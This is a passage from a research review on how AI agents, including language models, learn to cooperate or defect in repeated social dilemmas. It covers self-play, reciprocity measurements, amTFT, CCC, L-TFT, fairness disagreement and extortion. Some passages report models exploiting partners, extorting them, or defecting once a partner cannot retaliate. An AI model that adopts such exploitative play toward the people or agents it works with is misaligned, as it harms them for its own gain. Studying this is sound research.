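An earlier experiment seems to contradict Piche and colleagues. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the negotiation game Deal or No Deal, with each copy scored only on its own points. In each of up to ten cycles, they had the model play 500 games against itself and then fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. Its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. The highest possible average in self-play is 7.5.

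The rules explain much of the difference. In Deal or No Deal, both players get nothing unless their claims fit together, so two agents that claim everything score zero. In Piche and colleagues' games, two such agents each still get half of everything. GPT-3.5 also lacked basic skill before training, reaching a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games, compared with 96.4% afterwards. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics, so the experiment shows that self-play can teach a model to reach a deal in a game that doesn't reward refusing to compromise.

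Selection can also favour cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single-round games, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, they achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. That share rose to 99% under replicator dynamics, which made higher-earning models more common. In the single-round games, the same procedure reduced the share from 7% to 2%.

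So pressure to earn more for oneself can raise cooperation, but only when it acts by replacing whole models. A model that rewards cooperation gains from meeting others like it, much as TFT mutants do among defectors. Selfish self-play has no population of models to choose from and instead changes a model in small steps from its starting point. The effect of repetition also depended on keeping the same partner. When the models met a new partner every round and could see its record, they achieved only 23% to 32% of the possible gain, depending on how much of the record they saw.

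Fine-tuning a model on cooperative examples instead of selfish reward can make it more cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that cooperation often broke down when models could see more past rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw eighty. The researchers then fine-tuned another model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. This raised its cooperation rate with eighty rounds visible by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games.

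They argue that the forward-looking reasoning was responsible. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so Mistral-7B may partly have just learned to cooperate. It almost always cooperated in three of the games. This works well when the model plays copies of itself, but a selfish learner can exploit a model that cooperates regardless of its partner.

### How newer models play repeated dilemmas

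Many recent models cooperate conditionally, so they should be less likely than Qwen 2.5 to learn to defect through self-play. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measuring how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. The difference between the two rates estimates how strongly the model reciprocates.

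| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

These figures are rough because they combine several games and many kinds of partner, and because Affonso ran the frontier models only once in each setting. A model's rate after defection comes largely from long stretches in which both players defect, so it may not show how the model would respond to an isolated defection.

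Still, the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss, and another experiment is consistent with it. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and about 18% of the time with extortionate ones, whose strategies secure them the larger share of the gains.

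Overall cooperation rates in Affonso's tests ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this gap may come from the choice of opponents, because GPT-5 Nano played both fixed strategies and other language models, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies. There is also no common trend over time. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive generations of Google's Flash models. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

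These games had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, whereas people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of them.

GPT-5 Nano ranks near the bottom of the table, which is surprising because Qwen learned to exploit it. A model can defect almost constantly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and still accept a false claim in a negotiation, so its cooperation rate in one game poorly predicts how easily a partner can exploit it in another.

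Models that cooperate with copies of themselves can also end up defecting against a different partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with themselves and with one another. When any of them played an 8-billion-parameter model that defected, both ended up defecting. The large models protected themselves this way but didn't get their partner to cooperate.

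High reciprocity could change the outcome of self-play. In a donation game where a cooperator gives up half of what the other player receives, the gradient analysis predicts that two copies with Claude Opus 4.6's rates would move towards full cooperation, because they start well above the threshold of 0.5. Copies with GPT-5 Nano's rates would keep defecting. Piche and colleagues' self-play runs don't test this prediction, since their four models included none of these highly reciprocal ones and the largest had 8 billion parameters.

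## Can a conditional cooperator be built from trained parts?

Some recent language models reciprocate, but most agents trained by selfish self-play don't. A designer can build a conditional cooperator by training simple policies separately and adding a rule for switching between them. The rule has to detect whether the partner is cooperating, which is difficult when cooperation takes many moves.

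### Why joint-reward training is not enough

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both players' rewards. This worked in Coins and in Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game that Piche and colleagues designed for language models, but only when both players had been trained this way. The resulting cooperators did badly against defectors.

| Game | Two cooperators earn | Cooperator earns against a defector | Defector earns against a cooperator | Two defectors earn |
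|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 68 each | −56 | 109 | 2 each |
| Trust-and-Split | 49.9 each | 17.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 each |

In Coins, a partner gains 41 points by defecting on a cooperator. In Trust-and-Split, the partner gains only 0.7 points, but the cooperator still loses 32.4 and ends up 10 points worse off than if both had defected.

More training of the same kind wouldn't help. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting raises the pair's total from 5 to 6 points against a cooperator, and from 2 to 5 against a defector. An agent that maximises the pair's total therefore cooperates in both cases.

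Giving the partner's reward less weight doesn't produce reciprocity either. Suppose an agent counts its own reward at 70% and its partner's at 30%. In a single round, it does the opposite of what a conditional cooperator does. It defects on a cooperator, because defecting is worth 3.5 to it and cooperating is worth 3, and it cooperates with a defector, because cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 1.

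Joint rewards do help when the problem is coordination. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies games in which hunting together pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone brings a loss. If that loss is 2, a selfish agent hunts only when it is at least 75% sure that its partner will hunt too, while a joint-reward agent needs to be only 37.5% sure. In experiments with two learners, giving just one of them joint rewards worked almost as well as giving them to both.

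In a stag hunt, a player gains nothing by exploiting a hunter, so the selfish partner learns to hunt as well. The same paper warns that in a social dilemma the partner may exploit the joint-reward agent instead.

Instructing a language model to reciprocate isn't a reliable substitute for training. When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play in the style of tit-for-tat (TFT), it did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in either of their splitting games.

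### How amTFT keeps accounts

Lerer and Peysakhovich built approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) from two policies, a cooperative one trained on joint rewards and a defecting one trained by selfish self-play. It starts by cooperating and then repeats these steps:

1. It compares the partner's move with the move that the cooperative policy would have made.
2. If the moves differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is the debit, an estimate of what the partner gained by departing from cooperation.
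3. It adds the debit to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the defecting policy for k turns, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

Let Q(s, a) be the partner's expected reward when it takes action a in situation s and both players cooperate afterwards. If the cooperative policy recommends action c, the debit is

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c).

The agent chooses the punishment length k so that the partner loses more from the punishment than α times the accumulated debit, where α is greater than 1. It again estimates this loss by simulation, comparing k turns of mutual defection followed by cooperation with uninterrupted cooperation.

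Suppose, for example, that the partner earns 3 points a turn when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. The discount factor is 0.9, the threshold is 4 and α is 1.5. The partner departs from cooperation three times, gaining 2, 0.5 and 2 points. Its total debit of 4.5 passes the threshold, so the punishment must lower its payoff by more than 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75 points.

The partner loses 2 points in the first turn of punishment, and in each later turn loses 0.9 times as much as in the one before. The losses total 5.42 points over three turns and 6.88 over four, so amTFT defects for four turns.

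If the partner had stopped after its second departure, it would have kept its 2.5 points. The threshold allows such small gains because the debits are estimates, and without some tolerance the agent would punish a cooperative partner for an error in its own simulations. Raising α deters defection more strongly but also makes each false alarm more harmful.

Some false alarms probably still occur. Two amTFT agents earned 63 points each in Coins, compared with 68 for two pure cooperators.

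### When cooperation is the partner's best reply

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a partner does best by cooperating with an idealised version of amTFT, which has exact values instead of estimates and punishes any positive debit immediately. Let d* be the most that a partner can gain from a single departure, in any situation. Let V_C(s) be the partner's expected reward from situation s if both players always cooperate, and V_D(s) its expected reward if both always defect. The theorem requires that, in every situation,

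V_C(s) − V_D(s) > d*/δ.

The partner then earns the most by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates and defecting whenever amTFT defects. If the game starts in the cooperative phase and neither player makes a mistake, both cooperate forever.

The proof compares the partner's gain from one departure with its loss from the punishment that follows. The gain is at most d*. Punishment starts one turn later, so the loss is multiplied by δ and must exceed d*/δ to outweigh the gain. By assumption, endless defection would cause a loss that large. Since rewards are bounded and later ones count for less and less, some finite number of turns of defection is also enough.

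With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the largest gain from a departure is 2, and permanent defection lowers the partner's discounted payoff by 2/(1 − δ). The condition becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 1/2. amTFT therefore requires the same patience as grim trigger, even though it eventually forgives.

The theorem also assumes that the defecting policies are best responses to each other even when both players know that the punishment will end after k turns. If they aren't, the partner might find a way to profit during the punishment, and amTFT would underestimate how long the punishment needs to last. For that case, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training a separate agent to find the best reply to a punishment of known length.

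The cooperative policies must also be interchangeable. Players using different ones must still cooperate successfully with each other, and all the policies must divide the gains in the same way. This holds roughly in Coins, where each player collects its own colour, but not in games where the players must negotiate.

### Why amTFT judges consequences instead of moves

A simpler rule is to punish every move that differs from the cooperative policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with an agent modelled on grim trigger, which switched permanently to defection after the first unexpected move.

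In Coins, this agent behaved almost exactly like a pure defector. Two copies earned 2 points each, the same as two defectors. Paired with a pure cooperator, it earned 109 while the cooperator lost 56, so it was punishing a partner that had never taken one of its coins.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid because players can cooperate in many equally good ways. A player can often reach a coin by moving up then left or left then up, and two cooperative policies from separate training runs may choose different routes. amTFT's simulations give both routes the same value, so the debit averages zero and cooperation continues.

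The comparison doesn't fully isolate the benefit of judging consequences, since the grim agent also never forgives. But forgiveness alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because an agent that treats harmless detours as defection would soon start punishing again.

### An agent that watches only its own reward

amTFT needs to see its partner's moves and predict their effects. In Fishery, neither agent can see whether the other is letting young fish swim across the lake. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) for such games. It uses the same two kinds of trained policy but decides between them by looking only at its own average reward.

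Let ρ_CC be the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates with a defector. CCC cooperates while its average reward so far is above

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

and defects otherwise. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is, which is a different role from the α in amTFT.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold T, the partner ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection. The proof requires a game in which average rewards settle to the same level wherever play begins, so that early bad luck can't affect the average permanently.

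Despite these guarantees, a partner can gain by defecting occasionally. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 2.7. A partner that defects in slightly fewer than one round in ten keeps CCC's average just above 2.7 and earns almost 3.2, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. A smaller α reduces this gain but makes CCC more likely to punish a cooperative partner after bad luck.

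In a game of limited length, luck matters more, so CCC adjusts its threshold over time. It simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector. In place of ρ_CC, it uses a low percentile of the cooperators' total rewards up to the current point in the game. In Fishery, this was the 10th percentile, and α was 0.05. CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

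CCC needs much less computation than amTFT and did about as well in ordinary Pong, but in the risky version only amTFT deterred defection. A conceded point there carries no penalty nine times out of ten, so after a defector scores ten points, there is a 35% chance that its partner has lost no reward. In that case, CCC cannot detect the defection from its reward.

amTFT didn't do better in every respect, though. In risky Pong, two amTFT agents lost an average of 3.6 points each when they played each other, while two CCC agents lost only 0.2.

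Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an unfair split. A rule like CCC counts an unfair result against the chooser even if they picked the fairer die, whereas a rule like amTFT depends on which die they picked. People consider both, but give the result more weight than a purely forward-looking rule would. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that good agents will need both kinds of information.

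### What forgiveness and simulation cost

As the Coins results showed, a persistent defector can exploit amTFT again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last, which would give the defector fewer chances to exploit the agent. But an agent that sometimes punishes by mistake would also punish cooperative partners for longer each time.

CCC, by contrast, resumes cooperation with a persistent defector only when its average reward has risen above the threshold again. A partner can speed this up by cooperating while CCC defects, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". A defector that never does this gets no regular new chances to exploit CCC, but a partner punished by mistake may have to give up some reward to restore cooperation.

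amTFT takes a lot of computation because it runs a batch of simulated games after each unexpected move. The agent also needs an accurate simulator and its partner's reward function. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to replace the simulations in Coins with a neural network that estimates Q directly. Ordinary training wasn't enough because two cooperators never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of the moves the network has to evaluate.

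An extra round of training solved this, with one player mixing cooperative, defecting and random moves while the other cooperated. The resulting network was accurate enough to maintain cooperation, though it didn't work as well as simulation. amTFT adds up its estimates, so even a slight bias eventually pushes the total past the threshold.

### Partners that are still learning

amTFT and CCC use policies that are fixed before the game starts. If agents continue to learn afterwards, a partner's odd move might be an attempt to cheat or just an early mistake. In 2020, Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, proposed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) for this situation. They published it through the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems.

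L-TFT trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. To test whether the partner is learning to cooperate, it also fits two models to the partner's moves. The first assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the joint reward and estimates how often the partner explores. The second can fit any pattern of behaviour.

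If the flexible model fits the moves much better than the cooperative one, L-TFT treats the partner as defecting and punishes it for one episode of 20 steps. It announces the punishment so that the partner doesn't mistake it for defection and retaliate. A setting called q determines how strong the evidence must be. L-TFT requires strong evidence at q = 0.95 and much weaker evidence at 0.55.

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT against an exploiter that runs the same statistical test on its own behaviour and defects whenever it predicts that it will pass. The next table shows average rewards over the first 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. In these matches, the exploiter is programmed for an L-TFT with q = 0.95.

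| L-TFT setting | Two L-TFT agents | L-TFT against the exploiter | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.55 | −1.28 and −1.20 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| q = 0.95 | −1.11 and −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

The suspicious version catches the exploiter but seems to do slightly worse with its own copy, presumably because of false alarms. With standard errors of up to 0.1, the difference with its own copy could be chance. The cautious version loses about 0.4 a step to an exploiter that has guessed its setting correctly. The exploiter gains almost nothing, since it gets −0.98 and steady cooperation would have given it −1.

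In longer games, L-TFT and the exploiter reached mutual cooperation at every setting tested. L-TFT repeatedly punished an ordinary selfish learner and earned little itself.

These results depend on L-TFT having access to its partner's rewards and on a cooperative model that assumes a specific learning algorithm. A partner that learned to cooperate by another method might look like a defector. L-TFT also treats a partner as a defector if it has chosen a different measure of joint welfare, yet Clifton and Riché leave open which measure the agents should maximise.

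### Disagreement over how to cooperate

Every method described here requires the designer to define cooperation in advance. Most of the experiments define it as maximising the sum of rewards, which is a natural choice when both players benefit equally. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that people also care about how the gains are divided, but reply that a designer can train the cooperative policy on another objective, such as one that penalises inequality, and leave the rest of amTFT unchanged. This settles the objective for only one agent, and its partner's designer might choose a different one.

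In one game from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless they make the same choice. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2.

| Principle | What it recommends | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | Both choose B | 4, 1 |
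| Help the worse-off player most | Both choose S | 2, 2 |
| Maximise the product | Choose between B and S by a shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

Each of these outcomes is efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. But if one agent follows the first principle and the other the second, they keep choosing different moves and both get nothing. amTFT doesn't detect this problem, because it checks whether the partner gained by departing from the plan, and a partner that chooses S instead of the planned B only loses by it.

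In a more complex game, amTFT makes the opposite mistake and punishes the disagreement as if it were defection. Stastny and colleagues modified Coins so that both players must act together to collect some of the coins. Always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. An inequality-averse player therefore expects the disadvantaged player to take some other coins for itself.

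The table shows how well amTFT agents did with independently trained partners. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| First player's principle | Second player maximises the sum | Second player penalises inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
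| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two combinations with conflicting principles. The score was 0.12 in that combination and 0.92 when the players swapped principles. The likely reason is that before the swap each player follows the principle that favours itself, while after it each follows the one that favours its partner and so finds nothing to punish. If so, the risk of collapse is greatest when designers choose the fairness principle that suits them, which they have an incentive to do.

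The agents that accept either principle use a modified amTFT that checks, before punishing, whether the partner's moves fit another principle on its list. If they do, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles. In the worst combination, making the first player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making the second flexible raised it to 0.69.

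The drawback of flexibility is that a partner that insists on its preferred principle will get its way. Stastny and colleagues show that no policy avoids this problem completely. If two agents follow equilibrium policies for different principles, neither can earn more than the lower of its payoffs under the two principles. In the game above, the first player gets at most 2 and the second at most 1, which is worse for the pair than either agreement. An agent that does better than this with both kinds of partner is not playing an equilibrium policy, so some partner can exploit it.

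Not every game raises this problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic safety tests, reports that mostly the same outcomes score best whether welfare is measured by the sum of the payoffs, their product or the worse-off player's payoff. Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down, is an exception. The sum is often as high when only one player backs down as when both cooperate, while the other two measures are highest only when both cooperate.

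Language models can reach agreement easily when both sides aim to be fair. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), models bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. They agreed in 99% of cases when both sides aimed to be fair and in 32% when both were aggressive. When only one side was fair, they agreed in 84% or 55% of cases, depending on which side it was.

A shared idea of fairness doesn't guarantee an efficient agreement, though. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that negotiating models asked for equal shares of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. In almost half of these rounds, the models could have achieved a better joint result, because their projects needed different amounts. They chose equal shares without finding out what the other side needed.

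Another proposal lets agents revise incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players that act through programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' original choices would give both players a bad outcome, the programs can renegotiate to reach a better one. This offers some protection against failed bargaining, but only for agents that can make credible commitments conditional on what the other will do, which separately trained neural networks normally can't.

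## Which training partners teach an agent to cooperate?

A conditional cooperator can also teach a selfish agent to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new learners in Coins against partners with fixed policies. Learners paired with a pure cooperator or a pure defector learned to grab every coin they could reach, while those paired with amTFT, a conditional cooperator, learned to cooperate. Every learner maximised only its own reward, so the difference came from the partner.

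The payoffs from the Coins tournament show what a learner stood to gain in each case.

| Fixed partner | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 68 | 109 |
| Pure defector | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 |

Of these training partners, only amTFT makes cooperation more profitable than defection. But it doesn't teach the learner to cooperate conditionally, because the learner can earn the full 65 by always cooperating and so has little incentive to learn to punish defection. If the learner finishes training as an unconditional cooperator, it will do badly against defectors.

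Piche and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5 7B into an agent that plays much like tit-for-tat (TFT), then froze its weights. Across eight runs, selfish learners trained against this agent learned, on average, to cooperate with it. The same selfish training had taught Qwen to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which didn't protect itself with a TFT-like strategy.

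### Tit-for-tat as a teacher in 1996

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained a variety of Q-learners, some against the reciprocating strategy tit-for-tat and others against another Q-learner. All the learners facing tit-for-tat learned to play optimally against it.

This result shows that Q-learning can find the best reply to a fixed reciprocator, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat only if the learner gives enough weight to future rewards.

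Learners had more trouble with each other than with TFT. Sandholm and Crites say this is because a learning partner kept changing its behaviour and, unlike TFT, didn't start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation.

Piche and colleagues cite Sandholm and Crites's paper as evidence that small neural networks trained selfishly tend to end up always defecting, but the paper's results are more varied. Sandholm and Crites compared learners with different memory lengths and exploration schedules, using either lookup tables or recurrent neural networks. All had difficulty against other learners, but those with longer memories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. The benefit of longer exploration fits Barfuss and Meylahn's suspicion that the trials were too short for cooperation to develop.

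### Learning from random partners

A fixed teacher helps only a designer who already has a conditional cooperator. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn to cooperate without such a teacher. They used a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 so that the other player gains b = 2. Each player therefore gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

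Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learners could use the whole history of the current game but were not told what kind of partner they were facing.

Weis and colleagues tried advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient method, and their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict a game's moves and rewards. To choose a move, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to more reward. It then retrains the network on the games it has played and repeats the process.

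With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed one feature of the training at a time.

| Partners during training | Told who the partner is? | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half random strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Half learners, half random strategies | Yes | Mutual defection |
| Learners only | No | Mutual defection |

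In the second row, each learner received the exact probabilities of a fixed partner, or a marker if its partner was another learner. Cooperation collapsed even though the partners were as varied as before, so variety wasn't enough by itself. For cooperation to emerge, the agents also had to work out from their partner's behaviour how to respond.

These are averages over ten runs. The comparison in the third row is cleaner for A2C than for PPI, because removing the random partners took variety out of two stages of PPI's training. PPI agents normally start by learning to predict 200,000 games between random strategies, and Weis and colleagues also replaced these with games of random moves.

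Training with random partners can teach cooperation to an agent that remembers the whole game, because the agent can test its partner, cooperate with the few who reward it, and defect against the rest. Most random partners don't reward cooperation, and in Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis their average effect pushes a learner towards defection. But the learners in that analysis had only two probabilities to adjust and had to use the same policy with everyone.

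### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues think the random partners help indirectly, by making the agents adaptable. The process they propose has three steps:

1. Varied partners force an agent to infer what its partner is doing and find the best reply during the game. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent adapts to the history in front of it while its weights stay the same.
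2. An adaptable agent can be extorted. Its partner can behave in a way that makes cooperation the agent's best reply, while keeping most of the gains for itself.
3. When two agents both try to do this, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Training then reinforces the cooperation.

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered this kind of extortion in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortioner chooses it so that its payoff rises by χ points for every point its partner gains, where χ is at least 1. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that an extortioner never earns less than its partner, and that χ = 1 gives TFT.

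For example, in the game with b = 2 and c = 1, suppose a player cooperates with probability 3/4 after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects. These are the average payoffs over a long game.

| How often the partner cooperates | How often the extortioner cooperates | Partner earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 75% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Half the time | 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.625 |
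| Never | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner always earns 2.5 times as much as its partner, so χ is 2.5. The partner still does best by cooperating in every round, which earns it 0.50. It could refuse to cooperate and leave both players with nothing, but an agent that only maximises its own reward won't.

People can give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired people with computer players. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortioners averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

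### Why an adaptable partner changes the incentives

Ordinary selfish learners get no credit for teaching a partner that improves only in later games. An adaptable partner changes within the same game, so the learner's reward for that game includes the benefit of teaching it.

Suppose a partner cooperates at random half the time for ten rounds, then switches to its best reply for the remaining 90. The table compares the agent's approximate average payoff per round with this partner and with one that chooses at random throughout, ignoring effects near the end of the game.

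| Agent's policy | Partner random throughout | Partner adapts after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| TFT | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Extortion with χ = 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.19 |

Defection is the best policy against the partner that never adapts, but the worst against the one that does. The agent can learn this difference with a standard policy gradient because all the rewards fall within one game, so it doesn't need a model of how its partner's weights will change.

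Extortion earns the highest reward here, so it isn't obvious why two extortioners would end up cooperating. Two copies of the extortioner in the example, playing each other with fixed strategies, would soon stop cooperating altogether, because each cooperates only three quarters of the time after the other cooperates, and neither cooperates again once both have defected.

But each agent has a degree of reciprocity of 0.75, above the 0.5 needed to make cooperation worthwhile for the other. According to the gradient formulas for the donation game, both would first become more forgiving and then more willing to return cooperation. They would end up always returning cooperation and forgiving a quarter of defections, which is a form of generous TFT. Each would then earn 1 per round. Weis and colleagues' agents are neural networks with far more complicated policies, so this calculation only illustrates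 how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation.

### How well the experiments support this explanation

Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies and found that it learned to identify its partner and switch to the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the reward.

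The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, but the PPI extortioner earned only about 0.9. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better way to exploit its partner.

Finally, two extortioners played each other while both kept learning. The PPI agents came to cooperate, first within each game and then from one game to the next. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five runs later fell back into mutual defection.

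Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training, but their own explanation of cooperation suggests another possible cause. In this test the agents played only each other, so they no longer met the random partners that had made adapting worthwhile. If they stopped adapting, neither would have a reason to keep teaching the other. A2C did reach cooperation in the full training with random partners.

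Weis and colleagues argue that the method should scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. But Piche and colleagues' language models could read the history of each game, and selfish self-play still made them greedy. This is consistent with the experiment in which learners trained only against each other. The ability to adapt may not be enough if training never rewards an agent for using it. Weis and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks in one simple game, and they chose the A2C settings that performed best, so it doesn't show how reliably the method would work with language models.

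### What kind of variety matters

Playing against stored earlier versions also gives an agent more varied partners, but it didn't stop Piche and colleagues' selfish learners from becoming greedy.

The likely reason is that defection was the best reply to all of these partners. If the early versions always cooperated and the later ones always defected, a selfish agent had nothing to gain from telling them apart. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the best reply depends on which old version the agent faces.

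Some random strategies reward cooperation and many don't, so an agent benefits from finding out which kind of partner it has. Random strategies also stay varied throughout training, whereas the stored versions of a selfish learner increasingly resemble its greedy final version. The two experiments differ in game length, model size and much else, so comparing them can't prove that these differences between partners explain the results.

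Stored versions can still help an agent that has another reason to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues trained some agents with Advantage Alignment, which takes the partner's learning into account, and tested what happened without the stored versions.

| Game | Advantage Alignment with earlier versions | Advantage Alignment without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.96 | 2.84 |
| Split No-Comm | 111.4 | 82.7 |
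| Trust-and-Split | 41.3 | 42.1 |

In Split No-Comm, removing the earlier versions lowered the score to the greedy level of about 82.5. It made little difference in the other two games. The size of the benefit from keeping them is uncertain because each setting had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs.

A designer can also choose the partners by hand. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners in 20-round games alongside fixed "mentors" that played well-known strategies. The learners remembered two rounds, and their objective combined their own payoff with their advantage over the partner. The training produced a forgiving reciprocator, even though rewarding an advantage over the partner might be expected to encourage defection.

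This strategy usually copies its partner's last move, with two exceptions. It continues to cooperate if its partner defects in the first round, and it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. Two agents using this strategy can therefore recover quickly from a bad start, which two tit-for-tat (TFT) players can't do.

Because of this forgiveness, the strategy ends up cooperating with a pure defector every third round once play settles down. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector then averages 2.33 a round and the strategy averages 0.67. The defector would still do better by cooperating, which would earn it 3 a round, but the incentive to cooperate is much smaller than with TFT, which holds a constant defector to about 1 a round.

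Su and colleagues then put their strategy into an evolving population in which players tended to copy more successful strategies. The strategy took over, and the average payoff reached 2.938, compared with 2.900 without it. But the mentors included strategies that already rewarded cooperation, so this result, like the amTFT experiment, shows what learners can gain from such partners. Weis and colleagues' result is more surprising because nobody selected their fixed partners for being cooperative.

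### When agents can leave their partners

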